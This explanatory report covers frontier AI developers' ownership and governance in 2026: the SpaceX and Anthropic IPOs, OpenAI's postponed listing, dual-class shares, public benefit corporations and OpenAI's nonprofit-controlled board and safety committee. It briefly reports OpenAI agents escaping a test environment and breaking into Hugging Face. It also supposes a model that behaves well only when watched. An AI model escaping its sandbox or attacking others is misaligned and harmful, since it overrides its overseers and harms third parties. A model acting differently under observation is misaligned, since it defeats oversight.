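# Staying private, going public and the public benefit corporation in frontier AI

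## What private, listed and public benefit companies are

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Like any company, a frontier developer has owners, a board of directors and a legal purpose, and its founders have considerable freedom in arranging these. They can keep the shares private or sell them to the public, spread the votes evenly or reserve most of them for a few people, and write a purpose other than profit into the company's charter, its founding document.

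In 2026 the leading AI developers made different decisions about going public. SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February, sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did the same in November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began the paperwork in June but then postponed the sale, citing safety. These choices affect how much outsiders learn about the development of AI, and who could stop a company whose models had become dangerous. The most relevant laws are US federal law and the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

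### Shares, votes and boards

A share is part ownership of a company. It gives its owner a claim on a proportional part of the company's assets and profits, and usually a vote. Shareholders benefit from profits through dividends, which are cash payments out of earnings, or by selling their shares at a higher price. The US regulator's guide for investors, *Stocks*, distinguishes common stock, which carries votes, from preferred stock, whose holders usually have no vote but are paid before common stockholders, both in dividends and in a bankruptcy. Companies issue shares to raise money they never have to repay, in exchange for part of their future profits and, often, some control.

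Shareholders decide very little about the business directly. They elect a board of directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter. The board hires and can fire the chief executive, and it approves the biggest commitments. Whoever elects the directors of a frontier developer therefore indirectly decides who runs it and whether it releases a questionable model, even if they own hardly any of the company.

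A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. It can still be very large and have many outside investors. OpenAI, for example, was worth $852 billion in June 2026, according to ABC News's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A private company chooses its investors, mostly funds, rich individuals and other companies, and usually restricts how they resell their shares. It has to disclose almost no financial information to the public. OpenAI had still not disclosed how much money it was making when it began preparing to sell shares to the public.

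A listed company's shares trade on an exchange, where anyone can buy them, and the company must publish regular reports. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the three months to September 30, contains a balance sheet, a cash flow statement and management's account of the results. SpaceX made a profit of $4.4 billion that quarter on revenue of $14.6 billion (Williams, 2026, *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla*). A year earlier, SpaceX was private and did not have to publish such a report.

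### From a confidential draft to the first day of trading

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic's IPO followed the usual order of events and took a little under six months from the first filing to the last payment.

To go public, a company first sends a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The S-1 registers the shares for sale and describes the company's business, accounts, governance and risks. The company may submit the draft confidentially, which lets it go through the review, or abandon the sale, before competitors can read its accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft on June 1. It had not yet set the number of shares or their price. OpenAI announced its own draft a week later, explaining in a statement carried by ABC News that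 it expected the news to leak anyway.

SEC staff then send comments, and the company answers them and revises its filing. The staff check whether the company has told investors what it must, not whether the shares are a good buy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved the securities nor confirmed that the document is accurate.

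Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company that submits its drafts confidentially must publish its S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings in which executives pitch the company to large investors. The SEC kept that condition when it later widened the procedure, according to the law firm WSGR. The SEC releases its correspondence with the company no earlier than 20 business days after the S-1 takes effect, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission expands nonpublic review process for draft registration statements*. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest, about four weeks after its shares began trading publicly.

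Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, leaving the price blank. The price is based on the road show, where the underwriters (investment banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them) find out how many shares investors want and at what price. Anthropic's target range was $70 to $78 a share, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026). On November 18 the SEC declared the registration effective, which made the sale legal, and Anthropic set the price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026).

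Trading opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50 a share, and for a time the company was worth more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic got no money from that rise, because a company collects the offer price once and investors then trade with each other. The sellers would have taken in nearly $16 billion more if they had sold every share in the offering at the closing price.

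The sale closed on November 20. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at $93.5 billion, including those from the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and the rest went to shareholders who sold their shares in the offering.

### Share classes and the controlled company

A company can issue several kinds of share, called share classes, with different rights. The usual reason for having more than one class is to separate control from ownership.

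Suppose a founder holds 20 Class B shares with ten votes each and the company sells the public 100 Class A shares with one vote each. All 120 shares earn the same dividend. The founder is entitled to 17% of the profits but casts 200 of the 300 votes, or 67%, so the public shareholders cannot elect a director against the founder's wishes.

Under Nasdaq's rules this is a "controlled company", meaning a single person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The main requirements a controlled company can skip, unlike other listed companies, are having a majority of independent directors (people without significant ties to the company) on its board, and having independent directors set executives' pay and oversee nominations to the board. Investors still get the quarterly reports, but they lose some of the independent directors who could object from inside the company.

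If the company then sells another 100 Class A shares, the founder still has 200 votes, but out of 400, which is no longer a majority. Founders of any developer that keeps selling voting shares to pay for computers will eventually lose their majority this way. Anthropic avoided this by giving its co-founders a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many shares the company issues later.

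SpaceX's arrangement is simpler. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, and Musk controls the company through Class B shares. In mid-October the company had about 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares outstanding, so Class B made up 39% of the stock and carried 87% of the votes. Both SpaceX and Anthropic count as controlled companies.

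Neither is unusual in this respect. In 2025, 41% of all American IPOs involved more than one share class, as did 15 of the 31 technology IPOs, compared with about 10% of IPOs over the previous 45 years. The figures come from the finance professor Jay Ritter and are cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Big investors have opposed the practice for years but still buy the shares.

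### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe the company and its stockholders duties of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they must not put their own interests ahead of the stockholders', which they must ultimately serve. A board can still spend money on staff, charity or safety testing, and courts rarely second-guess it, provided the directors can connect the spending to the company's long-run value. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have a balancing duty: they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

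A PBC is a for-profit company. It has shareholders, can pay them dividends, and can make its founders very rich. It can be private, like OpenAI, or listed, like Anthropic, and its legal form does not determine how votes are allocated.

*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested in June that some investors would discount Anthropic's stock because its directors can lawfully put something else ahead of returns. A large discount seems unlikely, since the IPO priced above its target range and the stock rose 17% on the first day, but nobody can observe what an ordinary corporation with the same products would have fetched.

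### The price of computing power

These questions are more pressing because frontier models are expensive. They need data centers full of specialized chips, which developers commit to years before the revenue arrives. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that Anthropic's S-1 revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

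Compared with that, the money Anthropic has raised looks less excessive. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion before the IPO and still had $131 billion of it. The November sale brought in $91.6 billion, and a private sale alongside it brought in another $26.0 billion. With the cash it already had, that makes about $249 billion before bankers' fees, less than a third of the $800 billion. Much of the rest will have to come from customers, who paid $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

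Anthropic was selling shares so that it could make very large commitments to suppliers and meet them, not to stay in business. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz attributes its reported loss of $80 billion to accounting, because a rise in Anthropic's stock forced it to revalue notes it had issued. Some of its suppliers are now shareholders. Anthropic listed the buyers in the private sale as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid $83 a share, the same price as everyone else, for stock that generally has no vote.

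OpenAI's executives have made a similar case for going public. In late 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called an IPO the "most likely path" because of how much capital the company needed. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said in an April 2026 interview carried by ABC News that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets if you believe compute is a competitive advantage."

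Friar is right about the relative size of the markets, but private investors have supplied more money than seemed likely a few years ago. In May 2026 they put $65 billion into Anthropic, at a valuation of $965 billion. A month later SpaceX raised $75 billion in what was then the largest IPO in history. A developer that can raise $65 billion in one private round can choose whether to list, at least for a while.

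### The main developers in December 2026

Six of the ten developers below are listed or belong to a listed parent. Founders hold most of the votes at the four American companies among these six, so public shareholders who dislike the company's course can sell their shares but cannot expect to win a vote. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission guardian, a body without a normal financial stake that can override investors to protect the company's purpose. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

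Private companies do not have to publish who holds their votes, and the full breakdown is not public for Safe Superintelligence or Mistral. SpaceX's position could change soon, as Williams reported that Musk was weighing a merger with his car company Tesla in October.

| Developer | Legal form | Private or listed | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC | Private; draft S-1 submitted June 2026, IPO postponed | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors |
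| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Listed on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board; the seven co-founders' special share has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Parent listed on Nasdaq | Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through ten-vote shares |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Listed on Nasdaq | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares |
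| SpaceX, with xAI | Ordinary Texas corporation | Listed on Nasdaq since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through ten-vote shares |
| Safe Superintelligence | US corporation | Private | Not public |
| Mistral | French simplified joint-stock company | Private | Founders and outside investors; full split not public |
| DeepSeek | Chinese limited company | Private | Founder Liang Wenfeng, going by corporate records from 2025 |
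| Zhipu | Chinese joint-stock company | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Founders and allied shareholders were the largest bloc at listing |
| MiniMax | Cayman Islands company | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Founder Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes, at listing |

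## The case for staying private

Companies have usually gone public to raise money and to let employees and early investors sell their shares. A large technology company can now do both without a listing, as Axios' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to go public* (2026) pointed out in April. Private investors, including Middle Eastern governments, will buy new shares from the company and existing ones from its staff. The payments company Stripe has stayed private this way for more than a decade. A frontier developer that can do the same has less to gain from an IPO, so the drawbacks of a listing matter more.

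### What a listing could cost

A developer may need to hold back a finished model, stop a training run or spend scarce chips on safety tests while a competitor takes its customers. Altman argues that a company must be free to do such things. He said in an interview reported in September that OpenAI has to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A private company can explain a costly pause in confidence to a limited group of large investors who cannot easily sell. If the company is listed, shareholders can sell within minutes and push down the share price. Raising money and paying staff in stock then become more expensive, and people who bought just before the fall may sue.

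OpenAI made decisions of this kind in the summer of 2026. It froze some experiments, paused a major training run and tightened its safeguards, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). It had no share price to worry about at the time. But in September Altman defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", in which a nonprofit foundation controls the company, and which could survive an IPO. Staying private reduces the pressure on directors but gives them no additional legal power.

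Staying private also helps a developer keep its roadmap secret, meaning its unpublished plans for future models, research directions, computing power and release dates. A competitor who knew how much computing power a developer had ordered, and for when, could estimate how large a model the developer could train and roughly when to expect it. A listed developer has to describe its big commitments to investors in documents that competitors can also read, while private competitors don't have to disclose theirs.

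No executive of a frontier developer seems to have made this argument explicitly in public. The closest version comes from commentators and concerns finances. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, an analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook, argued in July that an autumn listing would have put OpenAI's 2025 accounts next to Anthropic's first operating profit. Leaked figures put OpenAI's operating loss for that year at nearly $21 billion, on revenue of $13.1 billion. A prospectus would also have required precise figures for OpenAI's spending plans, which had changed from about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments to about $600 billion of computing by 2030. Rolfes thinks waiting lets the new numbers age before regulators and short sellers (traders who bet on a fall in the price) examine them. That is a reason to keep secrets from investors, which is harder to defend than keeping them from competitors.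 Going public would also expose a developer's research roadmap less than its finances, since US rules require much less detail about research.

One argument for staying private is that it makes it easier to look for and share bad findings in safety research. Suppose a developer's researchers discover that a model behaves well only when it detects that someone is watching. At a private company, they can circulate the result, warn other developers and retrain the model, and there is no public market where anyone could trade the company's shares on the news. At a listed company, the same finding might move the share price. Lawyers would want to control who saw it before publication, and colleagues who own stock would have a reason to play it down. The worst outcome would be for managers to stop commissioning the tests most likely to produce bad news, because outsiders couldn't tell that they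 had stopped.

Nobody prominent appears to have put the argument in terms of share prices. Altman came closest in September, when he said of OpenAI's safety and alignment work, "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The argument is plausible, but being private gives only partial protection. News about a private developer can evidently move the shares of its listed investors. Rolfes notes that SoftBank, a listed Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% in Tokyo in June after reports that OpenAI might delay its IPO. A private developer's researchers also usually own stock, and their employer is free to keep a bad result secret.

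Finally, a share price is distracting. In *The real reason not to IPO* (2026), Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic used to be research laboratories without revenue models or Wall Street analysts to worry about. Altman said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company and expected it to be "really annoying", according to Benzinga. Staff check the price too, because a big rise can make it tempting to retire and a big fall makes a competitor's job offer look better.

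Before it listed, Anthropic considered limiting this kind of problem by making ordinary employees, as well as executives, sell their stock on rigid schedules, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*. Such schedules exist mainly to prevent insider trading, but they also leave employees with fewer decisions about when to sell, and so less reason to follow the price from day to day.

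### OpenAI's filing and postponement

OpenAI's leaders disagreed about when to go public long before they filed anything. Rolfes writes that Friar had been telling associates since October 2025 that she favored a listing in 2027, and that by the spring she was citing the company's spending commitments and the burden of public reporting. Altman wanted to list as early as September 2026, at a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI was not short of cash, because it had raised $122 billion from private investors in March.

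OpenAI announced its confidential filing on June 8, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It had not decided when to list, and it warned that listing might take a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company," which it did not name. The filing would let it list sooner if that turned out to be best.

Altman was more specific with his staff. In a Slack message that The Information reported on June 10, he told them to expect an IPO "within the next year", but linked the timing to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The faster this improvement seemed likely to be, the more reason there might be to delay. The world could change in surprising ways, he wrote, and "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time" (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'*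 (2026)). He also said the huge cost of computing could instead bring the IPO forward, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

This worry differs from the familiar one about quarterly results. Altman did not give the reasons for it, but two are possible. A prospectus describes a business that investors can roughly forecast, and a company whose product has begun to improve itself may be unable to write one that stays accurate for a month. The company might also want to change its plans faster than it could explain them to public shareholders.

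SpaceX sold its shares at $135 that same week, and within three trading sessions they reached $225.64. By June 23 they had fallen to $147.11, 35% below the peak but still above the offer price. On June 25 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning toward waiting until 2027 to list, and that SpaceX's experience was a top consideration. OpenAI's advisers had reportedly offered management a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to try for that valuation.

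In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month later, on August 20, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Friar, the CFO, had told staff the IPO would come in 2027, or earlier if growth held up.

Altman was by then talking mostly about safety. Around September 1 he explained to the journalist Alex Heath why OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run (Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*). A day later he told Axios (2026) he suspected that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He was talking about new models there and did not mention the IPO.

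On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Three days later, Altman told *Fortune* that, because of what was happening with safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public." Asked about the year, he answered, "I would say not 2026." *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that this was the first time anyone at OpenAI had ruled out 2026 on the record.

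At the end of November 2026, OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter. It was on course to burn $45 billion in cash that year, up from the $25 billion it had planned in February. Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, told employees in a memo that they should "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business." On December 8 he said that 2027 was the most likely time for an IPO. All this comes from Lichtenberg (2026), *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*. The memo is close to the reverse of the argument about distraction, because Brockman wants his staff to feel some of the pressure of a listed company before OpenAI becomes one.

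### Safety or price?

Rolfes argues that OpenAI delayed because it must have believed investors would not pay $1 trillion, since a company that expected that price would have sold its shares. SpaceX's fall suggested that small investors lose interest in a very expensive stock soon after the first few days, and OpenAI would have needed a great many of them. OpenAI did not have to accept a lower price, because it had plenty of private money and its employees had another way to sell. Rolfes published this explanation on July 13, before the Hugging Face break-in, and it accounts for the June reports without reference to safety.

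The dates also give Altman some support. His Slack message about self-improvement became public on June 10, before SpaceX had set its price, so he cannot have invented that reason in response to the fall in SpaceX's stock. But he already had commercial reasons to be cautious. The Decoder noted at the time that Anthropic's growth looked stronger and that OpenAI risked losing ground on its valuation if it listed then.

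By September the two motives had become very hard to separate. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm, and which has paused an important training run, should probably fix its safety problems first. It would also struggle to get a good price for its shares. Garfinkle, who writes *Fortune*'s newsletter on deals, called the safety fears valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns (Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

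The share price OpenAI expected was probably enough by itself to delay its IPO beyond 2026. This makes OpenAI a weak example of a company that gave something up for safety, because going public would have meant selling shares for less than it thought they were worth. The case for staying private could still be correct even if OpenAI had other reasons for waiting. Anthropic's successful sale in November does not settle whether price explains the delay, since OpenAI's revenue had stalled by then.

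A better test would come if OpenAI could get its trillion dollars while it still had serious safety work to finish, which might happen in 2027. Brockman said OpenAI would go public when it decided the time was right. In the remarks Lichtenberg reports, he did not make the date depend on safety.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, went much further to avoid commercial pressure. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to make a single product, a safe AI far more capable than any human, and to sell nothing until it had built one. The founders said this would keep their safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Without customers, the company also avoids a pressure that OpenAI faces whether or not it is listed.

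Investors were willing to fund this, and had put in about $3 billion by April 2025, when the company was valued at $32 billion. Rolfes reports that its valuation was the same in July 2026 and that it still had no revenue. He scored it lowest for business quality among the five AI companies he compared, as would be expected for a company that has chosen not to run a business.

Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Meta then hired the company's chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever took over the job. Staying private helps a founder turn down a buyer, but the buyer can still recruit the staff.

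Sutskever loosened the plan in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something before it reached superintelligence. His reasons were that building superintelligence might take a long time and that he had come to see value in letting the world experience powerful AI as it developed. The second reason concerns safety and weakens the case for the original plan, because a developer that releases nothing learns little about how its models behave among ordinary users.

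Safe Superintelligence also shows that investors this patient provide little money by the standards of the largest developers. The $3 billion it had raised by April 2025 is less than the $3.7 billion OpenAI burned in the first three months of 2026. A small research company may be able to operate for years without customers on that much, but a developer that trains the largest models and serves more than a billion people cannot. It is much less clear that private money frees such a developer from commercial pressure.

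### Private investors want returns too

Private investors are usually professionals who manage clients' money. A typical venture capital fund has to return that money after about ten years, so the companies it invests in eventually need to go public or be sold. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI by September 2026, as Garfinkle observed, and their chance to cash out still looked distant. They can wait for a while, but they expect a return.

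A private investor can also attach conditions to an investment, which someone buying a few shares on Nasdaq cannot do. When SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, the terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure its for-profit business by the end of that year. Few public shareholders have had that much leverage over the governance of a company controlled by its founders or by a nonprofit.

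A developer that stays private has fewer investors to answer to, but each may have more influence. Whether this is better for safety depends on who its investors are. A government fund that can wait twenty years for a return may not mind a six-month pause, but a fund that has to pay back its own investors next year will mind a great deal, and so will a chip supplier counting on the developer's next order. The company does not have to publish its agreements with investors, so outsiders often cannot tell which kind it has.

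### How long private money can last

Private capital is now so plentiful that companies list later and are much larger when they do. Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) gives this as one reason for the record share sales of 2026. OpenAI may still reach the limit of private capital, but Rolfes argued in July that its $122 billion March round would cover several years of spending, since the company then expected to burn about $27 billion in 2026.

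That looks too comfortable now. OpenAI would use $108 billion over two years, with $45 billion in 2026 and the $63 billion it had projected for 2027. This excludes any other cash or borrowing, as well as the cost of building data centers. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI's total cash outflow, including construction and investment, will reach about $110 billion in 2028 alone. OpenAI would then have to raise nearly as much as it did in its record March round, and do so again soon afterward, from investors who have seen it miss its forecasts.

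Developers can also borrow instead of selling shares. In June Anthropic financed $35 billion of chips through private lenders, so frontier developers can raise money this way. But borrowing might be worse for safety than selling shares. Shareholders may object when a company pauses a training run, but the company doesn't have to pay them that month, whereas it still owes its lenders interest on the agreed date. A heavily indebted private developer could therefore find it harder to hold back a profitable model than a listed one with plenty of cash.

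The case for staying private is therefore strongest when a developer has recently raised a lot of money, and it weakens as the developer spends that money. OpenAI was in that position in June. Its case will probably be weaker in 2027, the year Brockman considers most likely for the IPO.

### Selling shares without a stock exchange

Developers pay their staff partly in shares, which employees must be able to sell before they can use the money for something like a house. Private companies address this by arranging employee share sales, often through a tender offer, in which the company or investors it has chosen offer to buy shares at a fixed price for a few weeks. Each employee decides how many to sell, normally up to a limit. The company receives no money if outside investors buy the shares, but its staff can turn some of their pay into cash without an IPO.

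In June, Altman told OpenAI's employees about a sale of this kind, at $687.69 a share. Someone who sold 10,000 shares would have received about $6.9 million before tax. Rolfes thinks the sale relieved what is usually the strongest internal pressure to go public. He also expected people to watch its price as closely as a public share price, because it was based on the $852 billion valuation that the delay had called into question.

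This undercuts the argument about distraction, because employees of a private developer also have a share price to think about. It changes a few times a year instead of every second, which is surely calmer, but a single date on which a researcher can collect several million dollars is distracting too. Tender offers also weaken the claim that a private company can report bad safety findings without financial consequences. A serious finding in the month before a tender offer could lower the price or scare off buyers, and everyone with shares to sell would know that.

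### The shareholder limit

A company can end up with most of the duties of a listed company without holding an IPO. Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a US company with more than $10 million in assets must register with the SEC once one class of its shares has 2,000 holders. The threshold is 500 for holders who are not accredited investors, the legal term for institutions and people wealthy enough to buy unregistered securities. After registering, the company must publish annual and quarterly reports, even though registration raises no money.

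Two counting rules let a large private company stay below the limit. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count, and a fund normally counts as one holder regardless of how many investors it has. For example, a developer with 1,500 outside shareholders and 6,000 employees paid in stock would have a count of 1,500. If some of the employees sold shares to 600 wealthy individuals, the count would rise to 2,100 and the company would have to register. If they sold to a single fund with those same 600 people as investors, the count would be 1,501. However, the SEC can count a fund's investors individually if the fund exists mainly to get around the rule.

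The limit was 500 holders of any kind until Congress raised it in 2012. It helped push some well-known companies onto the stock market, since a company that had to publish its accounts anyway might as well list and raise money. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that the deadline for publishing accounts had hastened their decision to list, and Facebook faced the same deadline when it went public in 2012.

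Altman said in December 2025 that it was "wonderful to be a private company", but that OpenAI needed a lot of capital and was going to cross the shareholder limits (Fortune (2025)). The number of OpenAI shareholders who count toward the limit is not public. A company that passes the limit has 120 days from the end of its financial year to register. If OpenAI passed it during 2026, and its financial year follows the calendar year, it would have to register by the end of April 2027, whether or not it was ready to sell shares.

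## OpenAI's design: a nonprofit foundation controls the company

If OpenAI goes public, its new shareholders will own part of the company, but a nonprofit will choose the directors. The nonprofit came first and created the company to raise money. The current structure is a compromise between investors, who wanted something closer to an ordinary company, and two state attorneys general, who wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge.

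### The capped-profit company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. They soon realized that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, as the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

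The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. The cap limited how much each investor could receive, not how much the company could earn. OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment for its first investors and expected to set it lower for later ones. Someone who invested $10 million under the first cap could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If it succeeded, it might earn more than any other company in history, and the cap would direct much of that money to the nonprofit.

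OpenAI also warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and, as far as Fried and Reiter can tell, had a duty only to the mission. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, then took him back within days.

Investors had good reasons to want the cap removed. It would cost them the most if OpenAI succeeded hugely, and the chance of that was the main reason to invest. The cap also made their stakes awkward to value and trade, because investors with different caps held different claims on the same company, while shares on a stock exchange have to be interchangeable. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the capped stakes with "conventional equity". SoftBank later made half of its 2025 investment depend on the restructuring.

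### How the nonprofit kept control

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business as well. It would have become a minority shareholder that made grants in fields such as health care, education and science. But OpenAI could not do this without satisfying the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, because both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so an official elected in a state of about a million people legally represented everyone's interests in the nonprofit.

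Jennings began her review in October 2024 and coordinated it with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that, after talks with both attorneys general, the nonprofit would keep control after all. On October 28, 2025, the subsidiary became a PBC without a profit cap, called OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general agreed not to object to the deal in return for commitments from OpenAI, but they did not endorse it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the conversion, counted 20 commitments in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

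The foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the other 47%. The foundation's share has probably shrunk since then. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) estimates that it is now about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion, if OpenAI issued only new stock in its March 2026 funding round. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

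Nobody outside OpenAI can properly check whether the nonprofit got a fair exchange for the profits above the cap, because OpenAI has published neither the final caps nor the full terms of the warrant. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the value that passed from the nonprofit to investors in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The nonprofit's ordinary stake before the conversion was reportedly only about 2%, so it is now better off if OpenAI turns out to be merely very successful, but worse off if OpenAI earns the kind of fortune the cap was designed for. That seems a poor trade for a charity whose founders worried about exactly that case, though it did give the foundation a large stake it can spend sooner.

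### The power over directors

The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it alone the power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them at any time. These powers do not depend on the size of its stake, so it would still choose the whole board if it owned only 5% of the company.

Shareholders other than the foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months if the holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Not For Private Gain argues that this weakens the foundation, since investors could remove the directors who care most about the mission. Fried and Reiter think it matters little, because the foundation can immediately choose the replacements. They are probably right that the foundation would keep control of the board, but directors who want to keep their jobs may still be reluctant to displease Microsoft.

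The foundation also has vetoes, listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Without the foundation's written approval, the company cannot change its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. This last veto protects the foundation's votes from dilution.

### What directors may weigh in a safety decision

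In most decisions, OpenAI's directors have the same balancing duty as the directors of any other PBC. On safety and security issues, however, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general insisted on this rule.

Suppose the board has to decide whether to spend three months fixing a model that sometimes helps users break into computer systems. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the harm to the victims, but OpenAI's directors must not consider the lost sales. The charter also protects them from shareholders who disagree, since a director who follows the rule breaches no duty and has no liability.

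Financial considerations can still enter indirectly. A director might sincerely believe that humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that the company needs those three months of sales to do so. The rule allows this argument because it is about the mission. Outsiders, and perhaps the director, would struggle to tell it apart from an ordinary commercial argument.

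The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum counts every decision of the foundation's safety committee as one, and Fried and Reiter expect such issues to come up in many AI projects. But OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

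### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can order safety measures, including halting a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company also has to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, through a contract with the foundation. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers is public.

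The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

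### A release decision, step by step

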